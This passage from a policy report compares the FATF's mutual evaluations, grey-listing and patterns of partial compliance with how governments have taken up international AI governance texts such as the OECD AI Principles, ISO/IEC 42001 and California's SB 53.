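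These reviews achieve that precision by grading only the rules, not how well supervisors enforce them. A precise finding also does not guarantee a remedy. In December 2014, the Committee graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", partly because EU law exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives contracts with non-financial companies, but the EU kept the exemption.

The Committee has also run a kind of consistency test that the FATF lacks, although it tested banks rather than assessors. In 2013 it reported on an exercise in which 32 banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical loan portfolio. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed on how risky they were. These differences could move an outlier's capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. The FATF could run a similar test, without another country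 visit, by giving several teams the same country file and comparing their ratings.

The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, introduced in 2016 after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, is closer to the FATF's model. It assesses a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. A country volunteers, scores itself from 1 to 5 on a set of indicators, and then hosts a team of foreign experts for about a week. The experts and their hosts discuss the evidence and agree on the final scores, so the country has more influence over its result than in an FATF evaluation.

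COVID-19 gave researchers a rare chance to compare these scores with outcomes in a real disaster. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology and Infection*, found that the scores had little value for predicting how quickly countries detected their first case or how many people died. The correlation between a country's score and its deaths per million was 0.37, so countries with higher scores tended, if anything, to report more deaths. The scores did correlate strongly (0.82) with the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking by outside experts, but two measures can agree closely and both fail to predict outcomes.

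Other differences between countries could explain that result. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have older populations, and they test more and so record more of their deaths. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *The Lancet*, adjusted for such differences across 177 countries and still found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people was more strongly linked to infection rates. But Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, corrected for age and unreported deaths and found that countries with better scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower excess mortality.

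The Joint External Evaluation may also be a better guide to ordinary outbreaks than to a pandemic. In *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, Vageesh Jain and colleagues (2022) found that, across 96 countries, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths from other communicable diseases, but not with fewer deaths from COVID-19. Wealth and good government in general could still explain much of this pattern. Most plausibly, reviewers measured real capacities, such as laboratories and trained staff, but pandemic outcomes depended heavily on things their indicators did not cover, including whether leaders used those capacities and whether the public cooperated.

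### What reviewers can find out

A visiting team can learn much that a country's laws don't show. Singapore has a central register of the people who ultimately own its companies, and almost all companies have filed their details. The assessors asked how the register worked and found that the authorities did only basic checks on the filings and relied on the firms that set companies up to ensure they were accurate. They could also see when effort was misdirected, as with the thousands of money-mule cases, because they could compare the country's risks with its statistics.

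Assessors have weaker evidence when the authorities have kept no record. Singapore's central bank, which supervises most of the financial sector, had no complete statistics on the scope or findings of its routine supervision, which made up almost all of its supervisory work. Singapore supplied case studies instead, and FATF accepted them as evidence that the work was reasonably effective, although a government choosing its own examples will presumably choose favourable ones. The assessors criticised the missing statistics but still gave financial supervision a rating of "substantial".

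On any subject, a team reviewing a country can mostly learn only what its government knows. A team reviewing AI rules could find out whether the country requires developers to report incidents, whether an office with enough staff reads the reports, and what that office did about the last ten. But if a developer didn't report an incident, the office would have no file on it for the team to request.

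## How listing puts pressure on countries without legal force

A government that does badly in a mutual evaluation worries mainly about being put on the grey list. Listing can make foreign banks and investors more reluctant to deal with the country, so private firms do much of the enforcing.

### From a bad report to the list

The Plenary refers countries with very poor results to the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), the FATF committee that manages the lists. Under its October 2024 procedures, the FATF refers a country if any one of these is true:

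- It is non-compliant or only partially compliant with at least 15 of the 40 Recommendations.
- It has such ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions against terrorists, customer checks, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
- Its effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two of them.
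- Its effectiveness is low on at least six outcomes.

Singapore is far from all of these thresholds. A member government can also nominate a country based on specific evidence against it. The United States nominated Pakistan this way, and Pakistan was added to the grey list in 2018 and removed in 2022 after a crackdown on terrorist financiers.

Among countries that qualify for review, the ICRG gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). The rest go into a pool and aren't actively reviewed unless the ICRG calls them up.

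A country under active review normally has one year to carry out its roadmap before the FATF names it publicly. If it largely succeeds, it leaves the process without appearing on the grey list. If it doesn't, the reviewers draw up a revised action plan with deadlines and ask the government for a high-level political commitment to it. The country is listed once the government has agreed and the Plenary has adopted the plan.

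The consensus rule favours the reviewers, as it does with evaluation reports. Under FATF's (2022) procedures for the current round, a listing proposal that the regional group of reviewers has agreed on stands unless there is a consensus to change it. If the reviewers disagree and neither the ICRG nor the Plenary can settle the matter, the country keeps its existing status.

A listed country then reports on its progress to at least every second Plenary, or to every Plenary if it misses most of its deadlines. When it has completed the plan, a team of at least five reviewers visits, usually for two days, to check that the reforms are in place and likely to last. The Plenary then decides whether to remove the country from the list.

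### The grey list and the black list

The FATF also has a much shorter list for the worst cases, which almost everyone calls the black list.

| | Grey list | Black list |
|---|---|---|
| Official name | Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring | High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action |
| Usual reason | Serious gaps, but the government has committed to an action plan | No commitment, or repeated failure to carry out the plan |
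| What the FATF asks of other countries | Consider its findings when assessing risk | Apply extra checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures |
| Jurisdictions, October 2026 | 18 | 3 |

The grey list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, had 22 jurisdictions. On 30 October the Plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, and added none. The remaining 18 were Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

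Iran, Myanmar and North Korea are on the FATF's black list. Countermeasures against North Korea include ending relationships with its banks and closing their foreign branches. For Myanmar, the FATF asks only for extra checks, but it will consider countermeasures if there is no further progress by February 2027, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The FATF has also threatened Vietnam with unspecified "next steps", with the same deadline.

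### South Africa's way off the list

South Africa is a member of the FATF, so other members know it well and it had a vote on the rules. Its evaluation, published in October 2021, found it non-compliant or partially compliant with 20 of the 40 Recommendations, which was the threshold for referral in the previous round.

The government did a lot during its observation period, but it was late with the legislation. In December 2022 the president signed two laws, one on terrorist financing and the other on matters such as the ownership of companies and trusts. The FATF listed the country anyway in February 2023, with a plan of 22 actions. For many of them, the country had to show results, such as more investigations of complex money laundering.

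By February 2025 South Africa had completed 20 of the 22 actions. The last two required it to show a sustained rise in serious money laundering cases and to investigate terrorist financing more fully. It finished these by June, the reviewers visited in July, and the FATF removed it from the list in October, together with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria, as Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025) reported. South Africa had passed the main laws before it was listed, but took almost three more years to show that it was using them.

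Côte d'Ivoire got off the list more quickly. It was added in October 2024, had substantially completed its plan by June 2026 and left that October. Its reforms included closer supervision of banks and more money laundering prosecutions. But allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) cautioned that removal doesn't guarantee cheaper borrowing or more foreign investment.

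### Why banks react

The FATF asks little of banks that deal with grey-listed countries. According to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, the FATF doesn't require extra checks on customers from these countries and says that banks should not cut off entire classes of customers. It only encourages its members to consider its findings in their risk assessments.

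National regulators pass this message on to firms. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), for example, encourages the firms the commission licenses to consider the grey list when they assess customers and transactions. Some governments go further and impose legal duties. The European Union usually adds grey-listed countries outside the Union to its own list of high-risk countries, and EU banks must then apply extra checks. The United States has no such blanket duty, but a bank that holds an account for a foreign bank must consider how well the foreign bank's home country supervises it.

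Much of the pressure comes through the accounts that banks hold with one another. A bank in Abidjan that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs an account at a larger bank with access to the dollar system, called a correspondent bank. The larger bank earns fees from the account but risks a penalty if criminals use the account. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion in the United States, partly because it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it. The fees from a small bank in a risky country are trivial compared with a penalty like that, so the correspondent can sensibly ask more questions about each payment, charge more or close the account, even if the small bank has done nothing wrong.

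Investors can make a similar calculation and demand a higher return. The costs fall on local banks and companies, which then have a reason to lobby their own government for reform. The Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026) describes these incentives and notes that firms react to poor evaluations even before a country is listed. The logic is sound, though the institute sells compliance training and so has an interest in firms taking the ratings seriously.

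### How large is the effect?

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They compared capital inflows with and without grey listing in 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Because listed countries differ from others, they used machine learning to choose which characteristics to control for. They found that listing reduced inflows by a statistically significant 7.6% of GDP on average. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell.

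That is a large effect, since 7.6% of GDP is about as much foreign capital as many developing countries receive in an ordinary year. But the method can only control for factors that were measured, and a corrupt or unstable government may cause a country both to lose investors and to get a bad evaluation. Capital flows are also volatile, so a few countries with very large swings can strongly influence the average. The estimate is good evidence that listing can be expensive, but it is not a reliable forecast for any one country.

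Other studies found less of an effect. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used monthly data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments, but the number they sent did not change. This doesn't necessarily contradict the later estimate, because a few large investors could withdraw a lot of money without changing the number of payments much. The later estimate is harder to reconcile with *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), by Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro, which found no general effect of FATF listing on international bank flows. Louis de Koker, John Howell and Nicholas Morris reviewed the research in *Economic Consequences of Greylisting by the Financial Action Task Force*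 (2023) and found mixed results.

For a non-binding standard, though, it matters more whether governments change their laws. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) compared how quickly listed and unlisted countries made terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF asks. Listed countries did so sooner. The effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to international banking, as one would expect if the pressure comes from banks.

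Her comparison has a weakness too, since listed countries also get a detailed plan, deadlines and a lot of attention from foreign experts, any of which could speed up a law. On the other hand, comparisons between listed and unlisted countries miss the effect of the threat of listing. A country that passes its laws during the observation year counts as unlisted, even if it acted to avoid being listed.

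The threat of listing might push countries to act even if the economic damage is usually small. A finance minister who has read that listing costs 7.6% of GDP has reason to act quickly, whether or not the figure is right for that country. The evidence that listing speeds up legislation is fairly good, but the size of the economic penalty is uncertain. Neither the studies of legislation nor those of economic effects show that listing reduces money laundering.

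### Harm to people who did nothing wrong

When banks withdraw from a risky country, they hurt ordinary people as well as its government. The number of active correspondent banks worldwide fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, and small and poor economies found it especially hard to replace them. Migrants who send money home may have to pay more or use unlicensed channels, which are harder for the police to monitor.

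It isn't clear how much of this is due to the lists. Banks were also cutting unprofitable business and reacting to large fines, and they withdrew from places that the FATF had never listed. In 2013, for example, Barclays moved to close the account of Dahabshiil, which many Somalis in Britain used to send money to their families. Somalia was not on the grey list. Abolishing the list would therefore not solve the problem, though listing a country probably makes it worse.

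Banks may delay charities' transfers to dangerous places, and governments can use the FATF's standards as an excuse to control charities. In December 2020, a year after a critical FATF evaluation, Türkiye passed a law that was officially about the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also gave the interior ministry wide powers to inspect charities and suspend their staff, and human rights groups accused the government of using the FATF as a pretext. Despite the new law, the FATF listed Türkiye in 2021.

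The FATF says this kind of overreaction goes against its standards. It says that monitoring should not disrupt humanitarian aid, legitimate charities or remittances, and in 2023 it revised its Recommendation on non-profits to call for measures focused on those at risk. But banks face penalties for letting criminal money through and usually none for turning away a harmless charity. As long as that remains true, the FATF's appeals are unlikely to make much difference.

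### Who ends up on the list

Poor countries are much more likely to meet the thresholds. At a press conference in October 2026, FATF president Giles Thomson said that 84% of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. An average country in this group would therefore have low ratings on about nine of 11 outcomes, and six are enough for referral. A government that is short of electricity and doctors may reasonably put those needs ahead of hiring financial investigators.

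To try to fix this, the FATF announced that it would no longer prioritize a least developed country, as defined by the United Nations, unless members agreed that it posed a significant risk (FATF, 2024). If such a country comes under review, it can have two years of observation instead of one. The FATF also raised the general threshold from a planned $5 billion to $10 billion in broad money. It expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the new round. In October 2026, the Plenary also agreed to introduce assessments tailored to such countries (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026).

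These changes apply only to evaluations in the new round, so it will take years to see whether they work. Six of the 18 jurisdictions on the October 2026 list (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen) were least developed countries.

The other complaint about fairness is that powerful countries are almost never listed. None of those 18 jurisdictions is a member of the FATF, though members such as South Africa and Türkiye have been listed before. No G7 country has ever been on the grey list. But rich countries tend to have better laws and more investigators, so even a fair process would probably list fewer of them.

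But the thresholds also favour them, because they catch countries that are weak almost everywhere and miss those with one enormous gap. The United States got a low rating in 2016 for failing to find out who really owned American companies. A single low rating doesn't lead to referral, even for a gap this serious in the world's largest economy. During the review that produced the current rules, some governments proposed that one low rating should be enough to refer a member. Britain supported the idea, but other members blocked it, and people involved in the talks thought those members were protecting themselves. A proposal to add the rules on company and trust ownership to the core Recommendations also failed.

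Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, similarly argued in *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that the FATF should combine its gentler treatment of poor countries with higher standards for the financial centres through which dirty money flows. The next evaluation of the United States, which the Plenary adopted in October 2026 and plans to publish in December, will be a test of this. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners, which at least partly reopened the old gap in ownership reporting.

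### When listing works

Listing the United States might not achieve much, because the pressure depends on the listed country having more to lose than the market does if they stop doing business. Banks can refuse to deal with a small country, but hardly any international bank can do without dollars.

Listing also fails when a country has little access to foreign capital left to lose. Iran has not completed most of the action plan it agreed to in 2016, and North Korea has shown even less interest in reform. Both were already under heavy sanctions, so a further warning to banks added little pressure. Listing works best on countries, such as South Africa, that depend on foreign capital and have a good chance of keeping it.

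The firms in that market also need a reason to react. Banks pay attention to the grey list because their own regulators can punish them for ignoring risk. Without those penalties, some banks would probably see a listed country as a chance to win customers from more cautious competitors. A non-binding international standard thus gets much of its force from binding national law, usually that of countries other than the one listed.

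Finally, banks have to trust the assessor. Few could examine the laws and courts of some 200 jurisdictions themselves, so a credible public list saves them a lot of work. Its credibility depends on listing countries for their actual weaknesses. The 2024 reforms are a problem here because, although fairer to poor countries, they make the list a less complete guide to risk. A country with very low ratings can now stay off the list because it is poor, and a financial centre can stay off it because its one serious weakness doesn't reach the threshold. The list doesn't show these weaknesses, so a bank that wants to know about them has to read the evaluations.

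## Why partial compliance is common

In many of these evaluations, a country has most of the required laws but gets poor results from them. In April 2022, FATF reported that 76% of 120 jurisdictions had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012. But only about 10% supervised firms effectively, and few did well on the two weak points mentioned earlier, prevention by private firms and company ownership.

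The FATF's members, which are mostly large or rich economies, did better than jurisdictions that belong only to a regional body, but not in every area.

| Satisfactory ratings, 2022 | FATF members | Other jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Laws (average for the 40 Recommendations) | 85% | 73% |
| Effectiveness (average for the 11 outcomes) | 43% | 14% |
| Understanding and responding to risk | 83% | 19% |
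| International cooperation | 86% | 42% |
| Supervision of firms | 17% | 7% |
| Company ownership | 16% | 7% |
| Prevention by private firms | 0% | 3% |

Members are far ahead of non-members in assessing risks and helping foreign investigators, which ministries and police can largely do themselves. Their lead is much smaller where private firms have to change their behaviour. Only three countries were rated satisfactory on prevention by private firms, and none was a member.

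These figures somewhat exaggerate the gap between law and practice. FATF updated the legal ratings when a country improved its laws after its evaluation, but it kept the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. For Recommendation 1, on assessing risk, the share of countries with satisfactory laws was about half at the time of the evaluations and 75% after follow-up. The rise from 36% since 2012 also overstates the improvement, because assessors in the earlier round could mark a country down for not using its laws.

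There seems to be no newer average. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*, updated in September 2026, lists results by country. FATF published the first two reports of the new round in December 2025, and its Plenary adopted three more in February and two in June (FATF, 2026). These seven reports are too few to show a trend.

### Too few people and too little money

A government that means well can still fail to comply with international rules that are really aimed at private behaviour, such as limits on pollution from power stations. It has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, hire people who understand the technology and make firms obey, and any of these steps can go wrong. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) contrasts such rules with a ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which any government, however poor, can obey.

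The Montreal Protocol, for example, requires countries to report how much of certain ozone-damaging chemicals they consume each year. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the member states had fully met this requirement. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help.

The FATF asks for much more than an annual figure. A country needs financial analysts, specialised prosecutors and inspectors for thousands of firms. Transparency International's *Glass quarter full?*, which looked at the ratings of 30 countries in 2017, described under-resourced agencies as a recurring problem. Lack of resources probably explains much of the difference between members and other jurisdictions, but it doesn't explain why 83% of members, including some of the world's richest countries, also failed to supervise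 firms effectively.

### Costs that fall on organised groups

Rich countries often leave gaps in their compliance because a domestic group wants them to. The FATF's rules cover lawyers, accountants and estate agents as well as banks, since criminals often need their help to buy a house or set up a company. But in 2022 only 42% of jurisdictions had satisfactory rules for supervising these and other non-financial businesses, compared with 68% for financial firms. In a sample of 59 countries, banks reported suspicious transactions in line with the risks in 72%, while lawyers and notaries did so in 6%.

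Australia shows how long such a gap can last. It passed a modern anti-money-laundering law in 2006 and planned to extend it to lawyers, accountants and estate agents soon afterwards. Lawyers' groups objected that reporting on clients would undermine confidentiality and that the paperwork would be expensive for small firms. Parliament didn't pass the extension until late 2024, and the new duties began in July 2026. Australia had plenty of money and capable officials throughout, but the extension's costs would fall on a few well-organised professions, while its benefits would be spread across a public that hardly noticed the issue.

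Trade policy has the same problem. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, name pressure from domestic interest groups as the most conspicuous cause of breaches of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Their examples include American limits on sugar imports and Japanese limits on beef imports. They explain that governments tolerate such breaches because every leader expects to face a powerful industry in trouble at some point. Leaders therefore agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they badly need to.

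### Wording that leaves room

Negotiators often leave a rule vague because they can't agree on anything more exact. A government can then keep to the text without doing what the rule's supporters wanted. The GATT, for example, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competitors, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement in which the Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales, so there was no official quota. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the rules. They also warn that precise drafting creates loopholes of its own.

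Until 2022, the FATF's rule on company ownership let countries find out who owned a company from a central register, from records kept by the companies, or from information that banks already held. This suited countries with different legal systems, but it also let a government point to a source that nobody had checked. All the countries with good ratings in the FATF's sample combined several sources, but 84% of the countries that did so still had low or moderate ratings, often because the information was poor or nobody punished firms for withholding it. The FATF has since tightened the rule to require a register or an equivalent system, though governments can still argue about what counts as equivalent.

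### Standards that change faster than laws

A country can also fall behind without repealing anything, because the standard can change. In April 2022, 54% of the jurisdictions in the FATF's report had satisfactory ratings for Recommendation 15, on new technologies. Among the 53 that assessors had checked against the recommendation's newer rules on crypto-assets, the share was 23%. The others had earned their ratings under the older text.

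Singapore's lower ratings for company ownership may be another case. FATF points out that assessors in the new round apply the updated standards, so more countries are likely to get lower ratings even if their laws are as good as before. Soft law is attractive because it is easy to revise, but this also causes some of the non-compliance, since each parliament has to find time for a new bill after a revision.

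### Laws for the assessor and laws for show

Governments often time their reforms for the FATF's visit. Nearly two thirds of the 59 countries in the sample had completed a risk assessment in the year before the assessors arrived, and about a fifth had done so within the last six months. For more than half of the countries, it was their first risk assessment. Many countries had no time to act on the findings before the visit.

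Transparency International complains that scandals or "an upcoming FATF visit" too often drive progress. The complaint is fair, but a risk assessment written for a deadline can still be useful if officials act on it.

Mock compliance, the formal adoption of a standard with little change in behaviour, is worse because the government doesn't intend to go further. The best-known cases come from East Asia, where international institutions pressed governments after the 1997 financial crisis to adopt Western standards for bank supervision, financial disclosure and corporate governance. In *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, Walter (2004) asked whether such codes could start a worldwide "race to the top".

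Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008) found varying degrees of mock compliance with international standards in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand, despite outside pressure. This was because real compliance would have been very expensive for the private sector, where families controlled many firms, and politically difficult for governments. Carney's *Financial Regulatory Harmonization in East Asia* (2011) likewise concluded that those involved "generally feign compliance" with international standards on corporate governance.

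It can be easy to meet the terms of a rule without serving its purpose. For example, where companies must have independent directors, a controlling family can appoint old friends who meet the legal definition of independence but never vote against the family. On paper, the company looks the same as one whose board does its job.

Pretending to comply is tempting for a government when openly refusing would scare off lenders or investors but real compliance would hurt its supporters. The pretence works only if outsiders can't easily see what happens in practice. That also makes it hard to prove, since an underfunded regulator and one quietly told to do nothing may produce the same statistics.

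### The United States and its shell companies

The United States helped found the FATF and has often pressed other countries to follow its standards, but for decades it ignored much of the rule on company ownership. American companies register with a state, such as Delaware, and the states generally didn't ask who really owned them. FATF assessors found the country's laws non-compliant on this point in both 2006 and 2016.

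In 2008, senators introduced a bill to collect company owners' names. State officials didn't want the extra work, and the American Bar Association and the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto.

Companies began reporting in January 2024. The Treasury expected more than 32 million of them to file their owners' names in a database for investigators, and in March 2024 the FATF raised the United States' technical rating to "largely compliant". Business groups challenged the law in court. Congress did not repeal it, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, saying it wanted to spare small businesses the burden. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they made up well under 1% of the original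 number.

Some protection remains, because American banks have had to identify the owners of their corporate customers since 2018. The United States had the money, the officials and a working database, so lack of capacity can't explain the exemption. Nor was it mock compliance, because the Treasury announced the exemption openly. The law took more than 12 years to pass, and a change of administration was enough to undo most of its effect.

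### Help or penalties?

Chayes and Chayes believe that governments usually mean to keep their agreements because they have negotiated terms they can accept, their officials are used to following rules, and constantly reconsidering every commitment would take too much work. Countries usually fall short because the wording is unclear, their capacity is limited or big changes take time. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this tendency to comply, but they find it a useful starting point for improving compliance. Their approach, known as the managerial theory, is to clarify the rules, make behaviour more visible and offer technical and financial help. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful value.

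One argument about treaties is that governments comply partly because they feel bound by law. This reason is weaker for the FATF's non-binding Recommendations, although officials may still follow them out of habit.

Downs and colleagues defend what is often called the enforcement theory. They agree that compliance with treaties is generally high and that penalties are rare, but they don't think this shows that penalties are unnecessary, because governments may sign agreements that require little of them. They imagine a school board member who finds that, after budget cuts, school orchestras make no more mistakes at concerts than those in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. An agreement's depth, which is how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway, is therefore what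 matters.

Their model has two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation, so the threatened punishment has to be longer. With the numbers they chose, the threat of a tariff war lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%. Even the threat of a permanent tariff war can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the assumptions, but they show why a lack of cheating under shallow agreements is weak evidence that countries would comply with deeper ones.

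The history of oil pollution from tankers offers support for both sides. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but discharges were many times the legal limit. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, and inspectors could check for these tanks in port. The tanks were expensive, but almost every owner installed them. Making violations easier to see clearly helped, as the managerial theory predicts. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day.

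The FATF's figures don't fully support either theory. Members are on average three times as effective as other jurisdictions, which one would expect if capacity matters. But compliance also varies with how much a rule demands. Every member and 99% of other jurisdictions had satisfactory laws to stop bank secrecy from blocking investigations, while far fewer had satisfactory rules for supervising lawyers and estate agents. The more demanding rules are also harder to administer, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether countries are unwilling or unable to comply. The members' poor results in supervision and prevention are better evidence for the enforcement theory, because a lack of resources is least likely to explain failures in these countries.

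It is less clear which remedy works, because a country with bad ratings usually gets help and threats at the same time. South Africa, for example, was put on the grey list and given a detailed action plan. In follow-up in the 2013–2022 evaluations, countries also got credit mainly for better laws, so they had less reason to work on enforcement. The FATF's new roadmaps give countries three years to show results and should provide better evidence.

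### When partial compliance is good enough

Full compliance isn't always worth the effort. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to American speed limits. Drivers on interstate highways average perhaps 10 miles an hour over the limit, and the police mostly leave them alone. The acceptable level of compliance depends on how much harm violations do. Governments tolerate many late environmental reports, but in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end programmes that could have given them material for nuclear weapons. Money laundering falls in between, because small gaps in many countries may do little damage, but one country with very weak rules can attract criminals from all over the world.

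The FATF tells countries to concentrate on their biggest risks, so a government can reasonably spend less on checking types of company that criminals rarely use. Assessors can also mark a Recommendation "not applicable" if a country has no relevant institutions. Low exposure is a weaker reason for partial compliance when firms can easily move between countries. A country with no crypto exchanges may soon have some if it is the only one in its region without a licensing law.

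Staged adoption can also be sensible. The Montreal Protocol originally required countries to halve their consumption of certain ozone-damaging chemicals by 2000. In 1990, three years after signing it, governments agreed to eliminate them by the same date. The weak first rule was acceptable because governments later strengthened it.

A few questions help to tell such cases from evasion, whether by a government or by an AI developer that misses a voluntary commitment:

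- Did it say in advance what it would leave out, and give a reason that outsiders can check?
- Are the gaps in low-risk areas, or do they protect a powerful industry?
- Does it manage equally difficult tasks elsewhere? If so, lack of capacity is a poor excuse.
- Did the work continue after the assessors left, with a budget and deadlines?
- Has anyone faced a penalty for breaking the rule?

The US Treasury was open about its exemption and gave a reason for it. But the exemption is hard to defend as a response to low risk, because it covered the same companies whose hidden owners had led to the country's low rating, and the Treasury granted it when the database was already running.

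## How governments have taken up the AI standards

Governments have endorsed a series of international texts on AI since 2019, but no organisation rates countries on their AI rules as the FATF does on money laundering through its mutual evaluations. Finding out how much of these texts has become national law therefore requires reading the laws, which two groups of researchers did in 2026.

### What governments have endorsed

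The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. By 2025, 47 governments had signed up, nine of them from outside the OECD, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The OECD text contains five principles for AI systems, such as transparency and robustness, and five recommendations to governments, such as investing in research.

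ISO and IEC, private organisations made up of national standards bodies, published the technical standard ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI by setting a policy, assessing the risks, assigning responsibilities and auditing the results. A company can pay an outside auditor for a certificate, as Anthropic had done by January 2025. The certificate shows that the company has these procedures, but not that any particular model has passed a safety test.

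| Instrument | Date | Who has adopted it | Addressed to | Does anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | 47 governments | Governments and organisations that build or use AI | No ratings; the OECD keeps a database of national policies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | December 2023 | Organisations that choose to use it; governments don't sign it | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Private auditors, if the organisation wants a certificate |
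| UN General Assembly resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 | March and July 2024 | The General Assembly, without a vote | Mainly UN member states | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | The General Assembly, without a vote | UN bodies and member states | No |
| New Delhi Declaration (AI Impact Summit) | February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Mainly governments | No |
| Chair's Statement, World AI Conference, Shanghai | July 2026 | The chair issued it | Mainly governments | No |
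| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (binding) | Opened for signature September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, Japan and the UK; it binds those that ratify it | States and the EU | Parties must report to a conference of all parties |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding international treaty on AI, but it changes little for frontier models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that it deals with AI systems in general. The eight jurisdictions in the sample that negotiated or signed it therefore took on no duty specific to general-purpose models. The 1985 ozone convention was also binding but very general.

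The UN resolutions have the widest support and call for very little. Resolution 78/311 is about helping countries build their AI capacity. Resolution 79/325 set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, but neither is responsible for examining what individual countries do.

### Copied definitions

Legislatures can easily take definitions from non-binding texts. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The Council of Europe used this definition in its AI treaty. The EU's AI Act (2024), South Korea's framework act on AI (2025) and California's SB 53 (2025) have similar definitions.

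A shared definition helps companies tell whether a product counts as AI in each country. But it imposes no duties by itself, and governments have copied much less for the most capable models. Schwab and colleagues found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or a subtype of it in 17 of their 20 jurisdictions. Of these, 27 define "generative AI" and only eight define "general-purpose AI". Only the EU and South Korea also use a measurable threshold, the amount of compute used to train the model.

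### Laws that refer to standards

Voluntary standards can become binding if lawmakers refer to them in regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains. How binding they become depends on the regulation's wording. SB 53, for example, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

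SB 53 doesn't require a developer to follow ISO/IEC 42001 or any other particular standard. A developer could apparently write that it had considered the standard and adopted very little of it. But SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises in its framework to follow an international standard can therefore be fined for ignoring that standard.

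A law that relies on ISO and IEC standards also inherits their weaknesses. The two organisations' joint AI committee works on proposals from its members and usually revises a standard every five years, though it can start sooner. On that schedule, ISO/IEC 42001 would be due for revision around the end of 2028. Most of the standards are also behind a paywall, so people may have to pay to read a text that a law directs companies to consider.

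### The EU's code of practice

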